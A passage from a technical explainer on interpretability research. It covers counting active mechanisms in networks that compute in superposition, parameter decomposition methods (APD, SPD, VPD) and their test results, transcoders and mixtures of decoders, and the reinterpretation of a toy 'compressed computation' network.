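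A network needs fewer mechanisms if the facts follow a pattern. It could use one step to work out that a landmark is in Paris, then reuse that result for any question about the landmark's city. The number of mechanisms then depends on how the facts are structured, so counting the facts isn't enough to determine it.

### Where one mechanism ends

The network with 10,000 shared neurons has no separate piece of weights for each gate, so the removal test depends on what one chooses to remove. With five features on, three natural choices give very different counts:

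| What one removes | Total pieces | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's weights into all neurons | 1,000 | 5 |
| One neuron | 10,000 | about 815 |
| The read-out of one pair, followed by a threshold | 499,500 | 10 |

If we count each feature's weights as one mechanism, the network has fewer mechanisms than neurons, so it doesn't compute in superposition. If we count each read-out as one mechanism, it has 50 times as many mechanisms as neurons. *Compressed Computation*, which studies networks trained on this task, treats the read-out as a stand-in for whatever later layers would use. In a real network, later layers may use only a few of the pairs.

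The choice also affects how sparse the network appears. With 100 features on, 99.97% of the neurons fire, but only 4,950 gates are true, about 1% of the total. Readings average 10.8 for true gates and 9.9 for gates with one active input, and individual readings vary by about 0.3, so any threshold gets thousands of gates wrong. The share of true gates can therefore be small even when there is too much noise for the network to work.

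How the network is split into mechanisms determines whether a neuron's threshold is part of its mechanism. In the network with dedicated neurons, a gate with one active input receives 1 from its weights and −1 from its bias, so it outputs 0. Deleting the whole neuron changes nothing, but deleting only the bias changes the output to 1. If biases counted as separate mechanisms, the biases of all 4,975 gates with one active input would be active.

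Counting everything that can be read from the activations would count too many mechanisms. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read the AND of any two features from a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights, provided that few features are on. The read-out adds the activations of the neurons in which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. Later layers may not use any of these ANDs. They therefore caution that finding a concept in the activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. A gate counts as an active mechanism only if it affects the network's own output, not just a read-out that a researcher has added.

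## Mechanisms that read many features at once

An AND gate reads two features, but other mechanisms can read dozens. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix can compute a single weighted sum of them. A higher-rank mechanism computes several different sums, so it responds to a whole subspace of the activations. If such a mechanism reads the 50 attributes in Bushnaq's animal example, all 50 features can be non-zero while only one mechanism is active.

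### Splitting a linear map

Suppose a network stores the time as a vector pointing along a clock's hour hand, and one layer turns this vector by 90 degrees to get the time three hours later. The layer is a linear map in two dimensions, and both of the vector's coordinates are non-zero at eight of the 12 full hours.

A sparse dictionary can describe this layer with 12 features, one for each hour, so that only one is on at a time. Between the hours, the nearest feature can be up to 15 degrees off, which causes an error of up to 26%. With 120 features, the largest error is 2.6%, and each feature is on a tenth as often. The dictionary can keep growing this way while the layer stays the same.

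The clock is a two-dimensional version of the 2025 thought experiment by Braun and colleagues. We can't keep splitting the weights in the same way, because the pieces have to add up to the original matrix. The clock's matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each coordinate. We could try using 12 pieces instead, each reading one hour's direction and writing the direction three hours later. But these directions overlap, and the 12 pieces add up to six times the original matrix, so each has to shrink to a sixth of its size. At three o'clock, the matching piece then supplies only a sixth of the output, and the network needs nine other pieces to supply the rest. The finer split raises the number of active pieces from two to ten. Since the network needs both of the original pieces at almost every time of day, it makes sense to count them as one mechanism of rank two.

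*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested this on a small network that compresses five features into two dimensions, multiplies the result by a 2 × 2 identity matrix, and then reconstructs the features. The method had 20 rank-one pieces available for each matrix. It used five for the compression matrix, one per feature, but only two for the identity matrix. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it used 40 for the compression matrix and ten for the identity matrix.

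Another test network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. For the matrix leading into the neurons, the newer method found 100 pieces, one for each function. For the matrix leading out of them, it found 50 pieces, many of which were active even when the input called for only one function, so the paper treats them as a single mechanism of rank 50. An earlier method had split the second matrix into 100 pieces, apparently because the setting for how many could be active was badly chosen. The newer method also splits it too finely if its penalty on active pieces is too strong, and the output becomes less accurate. So the thought experiment works only if the method puts enough weight on reproducing the network's output.

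### The price of width

A mechanism of width d can have d² weights per layer, so one of width 40 takes up as much room as 100 of width 4. For a layer of D = 10,000 neurons with z = 5 active mechanisms, the capacity formula D²/(z²d²) gives these values, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Width of each mechanism (d) | Mechanisms that fit with shared neurons | Mechanisms that fit with their own neurons | Active width as a share of the layer (zd/D) |
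|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 2,500 | 250 | 2% |
| 400 | 25 | 25 | 20% |

Sharing neurons stops helping once d reaches D/z², which is 400 here. If occasional failures on rare inputs are acceptable, sharing helps until d reaches D/z, or 2,000, where the five active mechanisms would fill the layer by themselves. For sharing to help, the total active width, zd, therefore has to stay well below D.

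As with the chess mechanisms, merging mechanisms that are active together doesn't change the active width, so one mechanism of width 40 adds no more active width than ten of width 4 that would all be active. The mechanisms also don't all have to be the same size, since the argument in *Circuits in Superposition* extends to mechanisms of different widths and depths.

A wide mechanism adds less noise and takes fewer numbers to specify if its weights have low rank. When idle, it passes on only the stray signals that lie in the directions it reads. A mechanism of width 40 that reads two directions instead of 40 passes on about a twentieth of the mean square noise, so a layer can hold about 20 times as many such mechanisms at the same typical noise level. Each also takes only about 160 numbers per layer to specify, instead of 1,600. It can still read all 40 variables, but only through two weighted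 sums.

Using few layers helps too, because a mechanism that occupies two of 24 layers takes up no room in the other 22. Braun and colleagues therefore expect that when a network has many mechanisms in superposition, most will be low-rank or confined to a few layers, though they do not rule out some high-rank mechanisms.

### Calling the whole network one mechanism

A method that looks for the fewest active mechanisms needs to penalize large mechanisms more than small ones. Otherwise, since merging ten mechanisms into one reduces the count, it would keep merging until the whole network was a single mechanism. Every network would then have z = 1 and count as perfectly sparse. The capacity formula doesn't support this conclusion, because with z = 1 and d = D it implies only that the network has room for one mechanism as large as itself.

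Braun and colleagues derive such a cost from the length of a description. To describe what the network does on one input, one lists the active mechanisms. Picking one out of C mechanisms takes log₂ C bits, and each rank it contains takes a further α bits, where α is the precision with which one records its effect. An active mechanism therefore costs

log₂ C + α × (its rank, added up over all its matrices).

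One layer of the earlier network has 1,000 neurons and 500 mechanisms of width four, five of them active. If α is 8 bits, each active mechanism takes about 9 bits to identify and 4 × 8 = 32 bits to describe, so the five take about 205 bits in total. Treating the whole layer as one mechanism of rank 1,000 removes the bits for identification, but the description then takes 8,000 bits. The single mechanism would give the shorter description only if α were below about 0.05 bits.

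The same formula shows whether to merge a mechanism for cats with one for cars. Suppose each has rank one and is active on 1% of inputs, and they write their results in different directions, so that a merged "cat-or-car" mechanism has rank two. With about 1,000 mechanisms in total and α = 8, the average costs per input are:

| How often a car appears when there is a cat | Separate mechanisms | One "cat-or-car" mechanism |
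|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.36 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Half the time | 0.36 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Always | 0.36 bits | 0.26 bits |

As Braun and colleagues point out, the merged mechanism would be active more often than either of the separate ones. But it would also replace both of them. If cats and cars never appear together, an average of 0.02 mechanisms are active per input whether or not the mechanisms are merged, so the penalty on rank is the only reason to keep them separate. If cats and cars always appear together, merging the mechanisms reduces the number that are active without changing the rank in use, so it is better to merge them.

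The separate mechanisms would also lose their advantage if the network wrote the same result for cats and cars. A single rank-one piece could then read the sum of the two features, and "cat or car" would be a reasonable mechanism.

The threshold for merging depends on α. With α = 8, merging is better if a car appears in more than about 62% of the inputs with a cat. The threshold is 17% with α = 1 and 95% with α = 100. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting for how finely to divide the network, so the number of active mechanisms is partly a choice.

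One can also reach z = 1 with many pieces. One could take 1,000 specialised networks unrelated to the original, each good at one of its tasks, and add to each a thousandth of the difference between the original weights and the sum of the specialised networks' weights. The pieces would then add up to the original weights, and any input would need only one piece, but they would reveal nothing about how the original network works. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when one removes any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly. The specialised networks would fail this test, because leaving half of the other 999 in place would disturb the one meant to work alone.

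### Mechanisms that are always active

Some mechanisms may have to run on every input, like the rank-50 matrix in the test network. Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons has one such mechanism of width 500, and each input also activates five mechanisms of width 4. If the wide mechanism has its own neurons, 9,500 remain for the others. Capacity grows with the square of the number of available neurons, so it falls by about 10%, from 250,000 mechanisms to 226,000.

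If the wide mechanism shared its neurons instead, the active width would rise from 20 to 520. With equally strong signals in all the active neurons, the typical noise would be about five times as large. This is a good reason to keep mechanisms that are always active out of superposition.

A few such mechanisms therefore do little harm, but their widths add up. Ten mechanisms of width 500 would leave half the neurons and a quarter of the capacity for the other mechanisms, and 20 would leave none. The limit on active mechanisms applies to the mechanisms that share the remaining neurons.

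Biases add much less to the description length, since the layer has only 10,000 of them, compared with 100 million weights. They are also the same on every input, so the other mechanisms can compensate for them. Braun and colleagues treat all the biases as one mechanism that is always active. They call this a simplification, because in one of their test networks each bias belongs with the weights for a particular feature. Under the description-length formula, a mechanism that is always active adds the same amount for every input, so it has little effect on how best to divide the rest of the network.

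### Layers built from linear maps

Some researchers have built replacement layers whose units are whole linear maps, partly because of the problem in the clock example. Transcoders are dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how they handle addition with look-up features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Covering every pair of final digits this way takes 100 features. If the ten digits lay on a circle, adding 9 would be a rotation by nine-tenths of a turn, and ten rotations would cover every case.

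Their replacement layer computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x,

where the sum runs over all the units, called transforms. The gate φ(e_t · x − b_t) depends on how far the activations x point in one direction, and the low-rank matrix U_t V_t then acts on x as a whole. Training penalises each active gate in proportion to the size of its matrix, which discourages one big transform that is always on.

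The best arrangement found for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, mixed wide and narrow transforms. For each transform of rank 512, it had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so the transforms of each rank had the same total number of weights. This worked better than giving all transforms the same rank. The higher-rank transforms tended to be active more often. One responded to full stops, and another to text in Spanish.

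Even the smallest mixtures imitated the layer more accurately than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Lindsey and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that poor tuning may have held back the largest transcoders. In a different model, the mixtures also matched the original layer's responses to small input changes more closely than the transcoders did.

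An active transform can do much more than an active transcoder feature, so the two methods can have the same number of active units but different amounts of active machinery. With ten active features, small changes in the input can move a transcoder's output in at most ten directions, whereas ten transforms of rank 32 allow about 320. It is also harder to tell what a transform does than to tell when it is active. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that helped turn a "France" feature into a "Paris" feature.

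Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) use full-rank linear maps in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. An ordinary layer computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then turns them into an output with a single matrix, the decoder. Their Mixture of Decoders has as many hidden neurons as the original layer but thousands of decoders, only a few of which are active for each token.

The version for the smallest GPT-2 model has 21,490 decoders, each a 3,072 by 768 matrix. Storing them separately would take about 51 billion numbers. Instead, all the decoders share one base matrix, and each rescales that matrix's 768 outputs by its own factors, which reduces the total to about 19 million. Each decoder keeps the base matrix's rank as long as none of its factors is zero. But the decoders differ only in their 768 factors, so they are variations on one linear map, and the limit on independent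 mechanisms still holds.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every number of active units they tried, replacing a layer with a Mixture of Decoders harmed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder of about the same size. The error in the layer's output was up to ten times smaller. Individual decoders were about as useful as transcoder features for recognising known topics and steering the model's text.

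Training also produced an always-active mechanism, though it wasn't designed to. In mixtures with 32 active decoders, one was shared and performed a common base transformation, so the other 31 could specialise. Oldfield and colleagues could also train mixtures without a shared decoder, but these performed slightly worse.

These results show that a few linear maps per token can imitate a layer well, but they are weak evidence that the layer itself has few active mechanisms. In a Mixture of Decoders, the hidden neurons form a dense code that every active decoder reads, and one full-rank decoder can do as much as the layer's whole output matrix. Counting active decoders therefore has the same problem as counting the whole network as one mechanism, because the count can be low however much each unit computes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues also object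 that transcoders and mixtures of linear maps have a different mathematical form from the original network, so their units are hard to relate to the network's weights.

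## Decomposition methods that ask for few active mechanisms

Parameter decomposition splits a network's original weights into pieces and trains the pieces so that the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. A replacement layer can also imitate the network while using few active units, but its weights aren't the network's own. Three versions of parameter decomposition appeared in January 2025, June 2025 and May 2026. They differ mainly in how they test whether the network needs a piece on a given input.

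### Keeping the most influential components

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. Let θ* be the list of all the weights in a trained network. APD trains C components, P_1 to P_C, each a list of the same length as θ*. The training reduces three losses, which are numbers that measure how far the components are from meeting a requirement.

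The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights θ* and the sum of the components, P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C.

The minimality loss is low when a few components can reproduce the output on their own. For each input x, APD first estimates how much every component matters. Testing all combinations of removals would take far too many runs, so it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Multiplying the gradient by P_c gives an estimate of the effect of component c, known as its attribution. APD then adds up only the k components with the largest attributions and runs the network again with this sum, κ(x), as its weights. The loss is

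L_minimality = D(f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x))),

where f(x | θ) is the network's output on x with weights θ, and D measures the difference between two outputs. In practice, APD sets k for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

The simplicity loss penalises the rank of each matrix in a component. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along separate directions. The loss sums |λ|^p over the singular values λ of all the components in use, with p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, two singular values of 1 add 2 to the loss, while a single value of √2, which gives a matrix of the same overall size, adds only about 1.19.

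Braun and colleagues tested APD on the small network that compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix W stores one feature, and removing a column has almost no effect when its feature is absent. The five columns are therefore the mechanisms APD should find. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find them because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

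APD found all five. The average cosine similarity between a column and the matching component was 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, but the components had only 89% of the columns' length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components shrink because two of the losses conflict. Making a component smaller reduces the simplicity loss but makes the output less accurate.

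APD has more serious problems in larger networks. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components take 10,000 times as much memory as the network. APD also requires choosing k, the number of active components, in advance, although a decomposition should reveal this number.

Gradients can also miss important components. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from one component and −5 from another. Its ReLU output is zero, and a small change to either component would leave it at zero, so both attributions are zero. But removing the component that supplies −5 would raise the output to 2.

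### Removing random amounts

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) avoids all three problems. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ,

where subcomponent c reads the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. SPD doesn't need a separate rank penalty, since every piece already has the lowest possible rank.

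Instead of fixing the number of active pieces, SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance, g_c(x), on each input. A value of 0 means that one could remove any part of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that all of it has to stay. SPD tests the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0 keeps a random share between nothing and everything, and one with an importance of 0.7 keeps between 70% and 100%.

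If W′ stands for the weights after this partial removal, the full loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)) + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ |g_c(x)|^p.

The layerwise loss repeats the removal test on one matrix at a time. The numbers β set the weight of each loss. The last term pushes every subcomponent's importance towards zero, and the removal tests push it back up if removing that subcomponent changes the output. Without the last term, an importance of 1 for every subcomponent would give a perfect score.

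By removing random amounts, SPD can detect pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the input at zero, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary. If SPD instead keeps random shares r₁ and r₂ of the pieces, the neuron's output is ReLU(3r₁ − 3r₂), which averages 0.5 instead of 0. SPD can then reproduce the correct output only by counting the pieces as important.

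In the network with five features, the average cosine similarity was 1.000 and the length 99.3%, so the shrinkage had almost disappeared. With 40 features, they were 1.000 and 101%. SPD also needed less tuning than APD and worked on a three-layer test network, whereas APD had worked poorly with more than two layers.

In the test network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split one matrix too finely when the penalty on importance was too strong. The original code let the multipliers m_c fall below zero, and Braun and colleagues later found that preventing this largely eliminates the problem.

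### Active because non-zero, or active because needed

A latent in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder is active when its value isn't zero, but a parameter component is active only when the network needs it. In 2026, Braun and colleagues used causal importance to measure whether the network needs a subcomponent. They measured how strongly the subcomponent responds to its input separately, using the subcomponent activation, which is the dot product of V_c with the layer's input, multiplied by the length of U_c.

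The two can differ completely for a dense feature. Take the mechanism that works out whether an animal fits through a door, and suppose that it computes

ReLU(size + 2 × door − 1) − door,

where "door" is 1 if the text mentions a door and 0 otherwise. One subcomponent carries the size into the neuron. In a text about an elephant drinking from a river, the size is 0.8 and "door" is 0. In a text about the same elephant at a door, the size is still 0.8, but "door" is 1.

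| | Elephant at a river | Elephant at a door |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dictionary latent for size | 0.8 (active) | 0.8 (active) |
| Subcomponent activation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output with the whole subcomponent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Output with half of it | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output without it | 0 | 0 |
| Causal importance | 0 | 1 |

The subcomponent receives a strong signal at the river, but removing any share of it leaves the output at zero. If no other mechanism uses the size in this text, then size is a strongly active feature that no active mechanism uses. A count of non-zero latents would include this feature, but a count of important subcomponents would exclude all those that read it.

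A subcomponent that matters for an input must also respond to it, because removing a subcomponent whose activation is exactly zero can't change the output. Braun and colleagues therefore expect a network with superposition to have many more subcomponents that respond to an input than matter for it.

Causal importance also depends on the rest of the network and on which part of the output is being explained. A subcomponent that writes a strong signal has zero importance if a later layer suppresses that signal. When Braun and colleagues searched only for the subcomponents behind a particular prediction, the resulting set left out many that mattered for the model's full output.

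### Searching for the most harmful removal

Random removal mainly tests typical cases. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents with zero importance each push an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel when all of them are present. With random shares, the typical error is about 0.9. Keeping only the 500 that push up gives an error of 50, but random sampling would almost never find this combination.

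Braun and colleagues found such combinations when they trained language-model decompositions with random removal alone. The worst removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that looks for harmful values of r_c. VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses, which it averages over the tokens in a batch where that applies:

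| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the largest D(f(x \| W), f(x \| W′)) that the optimiser can find by changing r | The output survives even harmful removals. |
| Random | D(f(x \| W), f(x \| W′)) for random r | The output survives typical removals. |
| Importance | Σ \|g_c\|^p | Few subcomponents matter on each token. |
| Frequency | Σ \|g_c\|^p × log₂(1 + n_c) | Each subcomponent matters on few tokens. |
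| Remainder | mean square of W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ | The subcomponents add up to the weights. |

In the frequency loss, n_c is the sum of |g_c|^p over all tokens in the batch. The exponent p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 at the start of training and about 0.4 at the end, so the importance loss gradually becomes more like a count of active subcomponents.

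The frequency loss is included because a rank-one subcomponent can still implement several unrelated mechanisms. In a small ping-pong network with 64 mechanisms, eight rank-one mechanisms that share a block of neurons can add up to one rank-one matrix. Only one mechanism runs at a time, so the number of active subcomponents is the same whether the eight are merged or separate, but the frequency loss is lower when they are separate. If one subcomponent matters on 1,000 tokens, its loss is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two subcomponents that each matter on 500 of those tokens have a combined loss of about 8,970.

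The remainder holds whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce, and VPD always treats it as unimportant. The optimiser can remove any part of the remainder, so leaving necessary computations there would increase the adversarial loss.

A test that uses an unrestricted optimiser would be too strict, because idle mechanisms in superposition still produce stray signals. In the earlier example with 1,000 neurons and 500 mechanisms, 25 of them active, these signals amounted to only about 45% of the real signal, because positive and negative ones mostly cancelled. The optimiser could remove just the idle mechanisms with negative contributions, which would raise this to roughly 140%. Hundreds of idle mechanisms would then count as active.

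To avoid this, Braun and colleagues make it hard for the optimiser to adapt to the noise in a single text. When they evaluate a decomposition, they apply the same removal to every token in the batch. During training, each position in the batch has its own removal values, but these carry over from one batch to the next, and the optimiser adjusts them only three times per batch. A removal that does harm under these restrictions probably reveals a systematic fault.

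### A language model with 205 active subcomponents per token

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention blocks and MLPs (an MLP is the part of a layer that contains the neurons). These matrices hold about 28 million weights and exclude those that convert tokens to activations and back.

Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. An average token needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%.

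| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Two subcomponents in the second layer are almost always active. One is in the matrix that computes attention queries and matters on 96.7% of tokens, and the other is in the matrix that computes keys and matters on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect.

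The 9,972 subcomponents can't make up all of the decomposed weights. Each matrix has a rank of up to 768, for a total of up to 18,432, and each subcomponent can add at most one to the rank. If the matrices have full rank, nearly half of this total must come from pieces that VPD treats as almost never needed. Some of those pieces may matter for rare facts, since a subcomponent needed on one token in ten million would fall below the cutoff.

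The model's MLPs have 12,288 neurons, more than the number of subcomponents in use, so the subcomponent count is not direct evidence that the model performs more computations than it has neurons.

How well the important subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the other subcomponents. Braun and colleagues measured next-token prediction error as cross-entropy and worked out how much of its original training the model would have needed to reach the same error.

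| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant subcomponents removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore preserve most of the model's ordinary behaviour, but they lose improvements that took most of the training to achieve.

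The adversarial results are weaker. Braun and colleagues measured them with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful removal, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They report a divergence of about 67 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so a long enough search can make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing while removing only subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant.

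### How the results compare with transcoders

Braun and colleagues also replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders. Some imitated one layer at a time, and others used latents that write to several layers. When the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reproduce a layer's activations, VPD increased the prediction error less than they did, whether the methods were matched on active units per matrix, active units per reconstructed layer or active parameters.

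Part of this advantage came from different training goals, since VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output. The best transcoders trained for the same goal did better than VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the error by as little as 0.18, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when other transcoders had already altered those activations. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions.

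Transcoders also split features more finely as their dictionaries grow. When Braun and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens, while transcoders used nearly all their latents. Of the latents in a small single-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for VPD over the same increase in size.

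The online post from the first section objected that a search for few active parts per input might not account for the total number of parts. VPD doesn't directly minimise the total, but the total stayed almost constant even when there was room for many more.

VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To test this, they gave a language model several texts in which a unit was active and one in which it wasn't, and the model had to pick the odd one out.

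### Finding sparsity after training for it

VPD's training penalizes active subcomponents, so finding few is weak evidence that the network itself uses few mechanisms. A stronger penalty would give fewer than 205 active subcomponents but a less accurate output, so the number means little without the reconstruction error.

A low count with a small error isn't enough either. Braun and colleagues say they could easily train VPD to produce an almost perfect output from the important subcomponents alone. This would not show that VPD had captured more of the model's computation, because the choice of subcomponents can itself carry information about the correct output. The network that predicts importance has the capacity to encode such information. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed, and it reads the text both before and after each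 token.

Requiring the components to add up to the original weights prevents the endless splitting that transcoders allow, but it doesn't rule out invented components, like the 1,000 unrelated specialised networks in the earlier example.

The removal tests exclude most such inventions. A decomposition that passes them also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the network should give nearly the right output on both texts when it contains both sets.

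VPD only partly passes, as the searches of 160 and 320 steps show. Braun and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest testing the removals that someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also accept that idle mechanisms in superposition slightly affect the output, so leaving them out makes the description shorter but somewhat less accurate.

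Other results suggest that these methods don't simply impose sparsity. When SPD decomposed a network with an identity matrix in the middle, it kept all of that matrix's pieces active on almost every input. VPD likewise found the two attention subcomponents that are almost always on. A method that made everything look sparse should have missed these cases. However, they are much simpler than a whole language model.

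VPD's sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same when the number of available subcomponents changed, but the subcomponents themselves differed between runs. When Braun and colleagues changed only the random starting values, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was just 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. For the directions alone, the averages were 0.48 for writing and 0.52 for reading, compared with 0.61 to 0.81 for the latents of ordinary transcoders and 0.35 to 0.44 for transcoders trained on the final output.

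Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the number of active mechanisms could be well defined even if their identities are not. The low agreement could also mean that VPD often fails to find the right mechanisms. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without a network whose mechanisms are known.

### Weights that add and computations that don't

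All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights. Any set of weights can be written as such a sum, but the network's computation need not be the sum of what the mechanisms compute separately.

Even two purely linear layers show the difference. Suppose that one component has the matrices A₁ and A₂ in the two layers, and another has B₁ and B₂. The combined network computes

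(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁) = A₂A₁ + B₂B₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁.

The first two terms are what the components compute separately. The other two are mixed terms, in which one component processes the other's result. The separate results add up to the total output only if the mixed terms are negligible. These terms are zero if A₂ and B₂ each read directions that only their own component writes to. In superposition, the directions overlap, so the mixed terms become interference.

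ReLUs cause further interactions. If one component sends 2 to a neuron and another sends −1.5, the neuron outputs 2 for the first alone, 0 for the second alone, and 0.5 for both together. A list of active components doesn't fully explain the output unless it also describes how they combine. This matters for the claim that few mechanisms are active, because a small number of components with complicated interactions could be as hard to understand as a larger number of independent ones.

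Attention is a more manageable example. Before the softmax, each attention score is an exact sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs. One pair accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens, though neither subcomponent could produce it alone.

Interactions at the neurons are harder to describe. Braun and colleagues argue that training discourages unrelated mechanisms from interacting there, because a mechanism that looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower would give wrong answers if a mechanism that calculates months disturbed it. They also suspect that strong interactions would make it harder to remove many subcomponents safely, so a decomposition that passes the removal tests may have fewer strong interactions.

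Braun and colleagues made a rough check by measuring how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons on the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below a subcomponent's score with itself. Many of the high scores were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had many more interactions, which they take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed that layer badly. The measure doesn't show how much any interaction changes the model's output.

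The methods also depend on assumptions about what counts as one mechanism. APD measures rank separately in each layer, so a computation spread over several layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one layer. VPD splits each matrix separately, then groups the pieces that matter on the same token. This can miss mechanisms whose parts work on different tokens, such as a query at one token and a key at an earlier one. The 205 active subcomponents are therefore not a count of separate mechanisms. Braun and colleagues seldom used the groups in their analysis.

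## Whether trained networks compute this way

The hand-built networks show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Researchers have tested whether it does, using small networks trained to compute more functions than they have neurons. The best-known network has 50 neurons for 100 functions, and its interpretation has changed twice since it appeared.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

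Braun and colleagues introduced this network in January 2025 to test their first decomposition method. Its input is 100 features, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). Each feature has a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this stream and add their results to it. The output for a feature is then the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction.

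Without superposition, the network could give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a function causes a mean square error of 1/6 when its feature is on, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this and spread each function over several neurons, which looked like computation in superposition. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should, and they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

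Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared as an online post in June 2025, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The stream was supposed to deliver each x unchanged, so that the neurons only had to add ReLU(x). But random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the reading of each feature also contains a little of every other active feature. The neurons therefore have to correct these errors as well as compute the ReLUs. Training the network is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network to produce

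y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the list of all 100 features and the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

If the network computed the ReLUs in superposition, it should still reach an error below 0.083 when M is zero, but on sparse inputs it didn't. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network without the mixing term it had been trained with, its error immediately rose to 0.083. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage was largest when the entries of M were typically about 0.03, close to the overlap in the original network.

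The neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space that M determines. Bhagat and colleagues beat 0.083 with weights they derived from M alone, but they didn't match the trained network's performance, so they have not fully explained how it works.

The parameter decomposition method SPD found one piece for each of the 100 functions, but this doesn't show that it can separate computations in superposition, because the network probably wasn't computing in superposition.

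### A loss that punishes large errors

Removing the residual connection removes the mixing term, but it doesn't produce superposition. With squared error, the network still learns only half the functions. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, July 2026) reported that this changes when a network without the connection is trained to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead.

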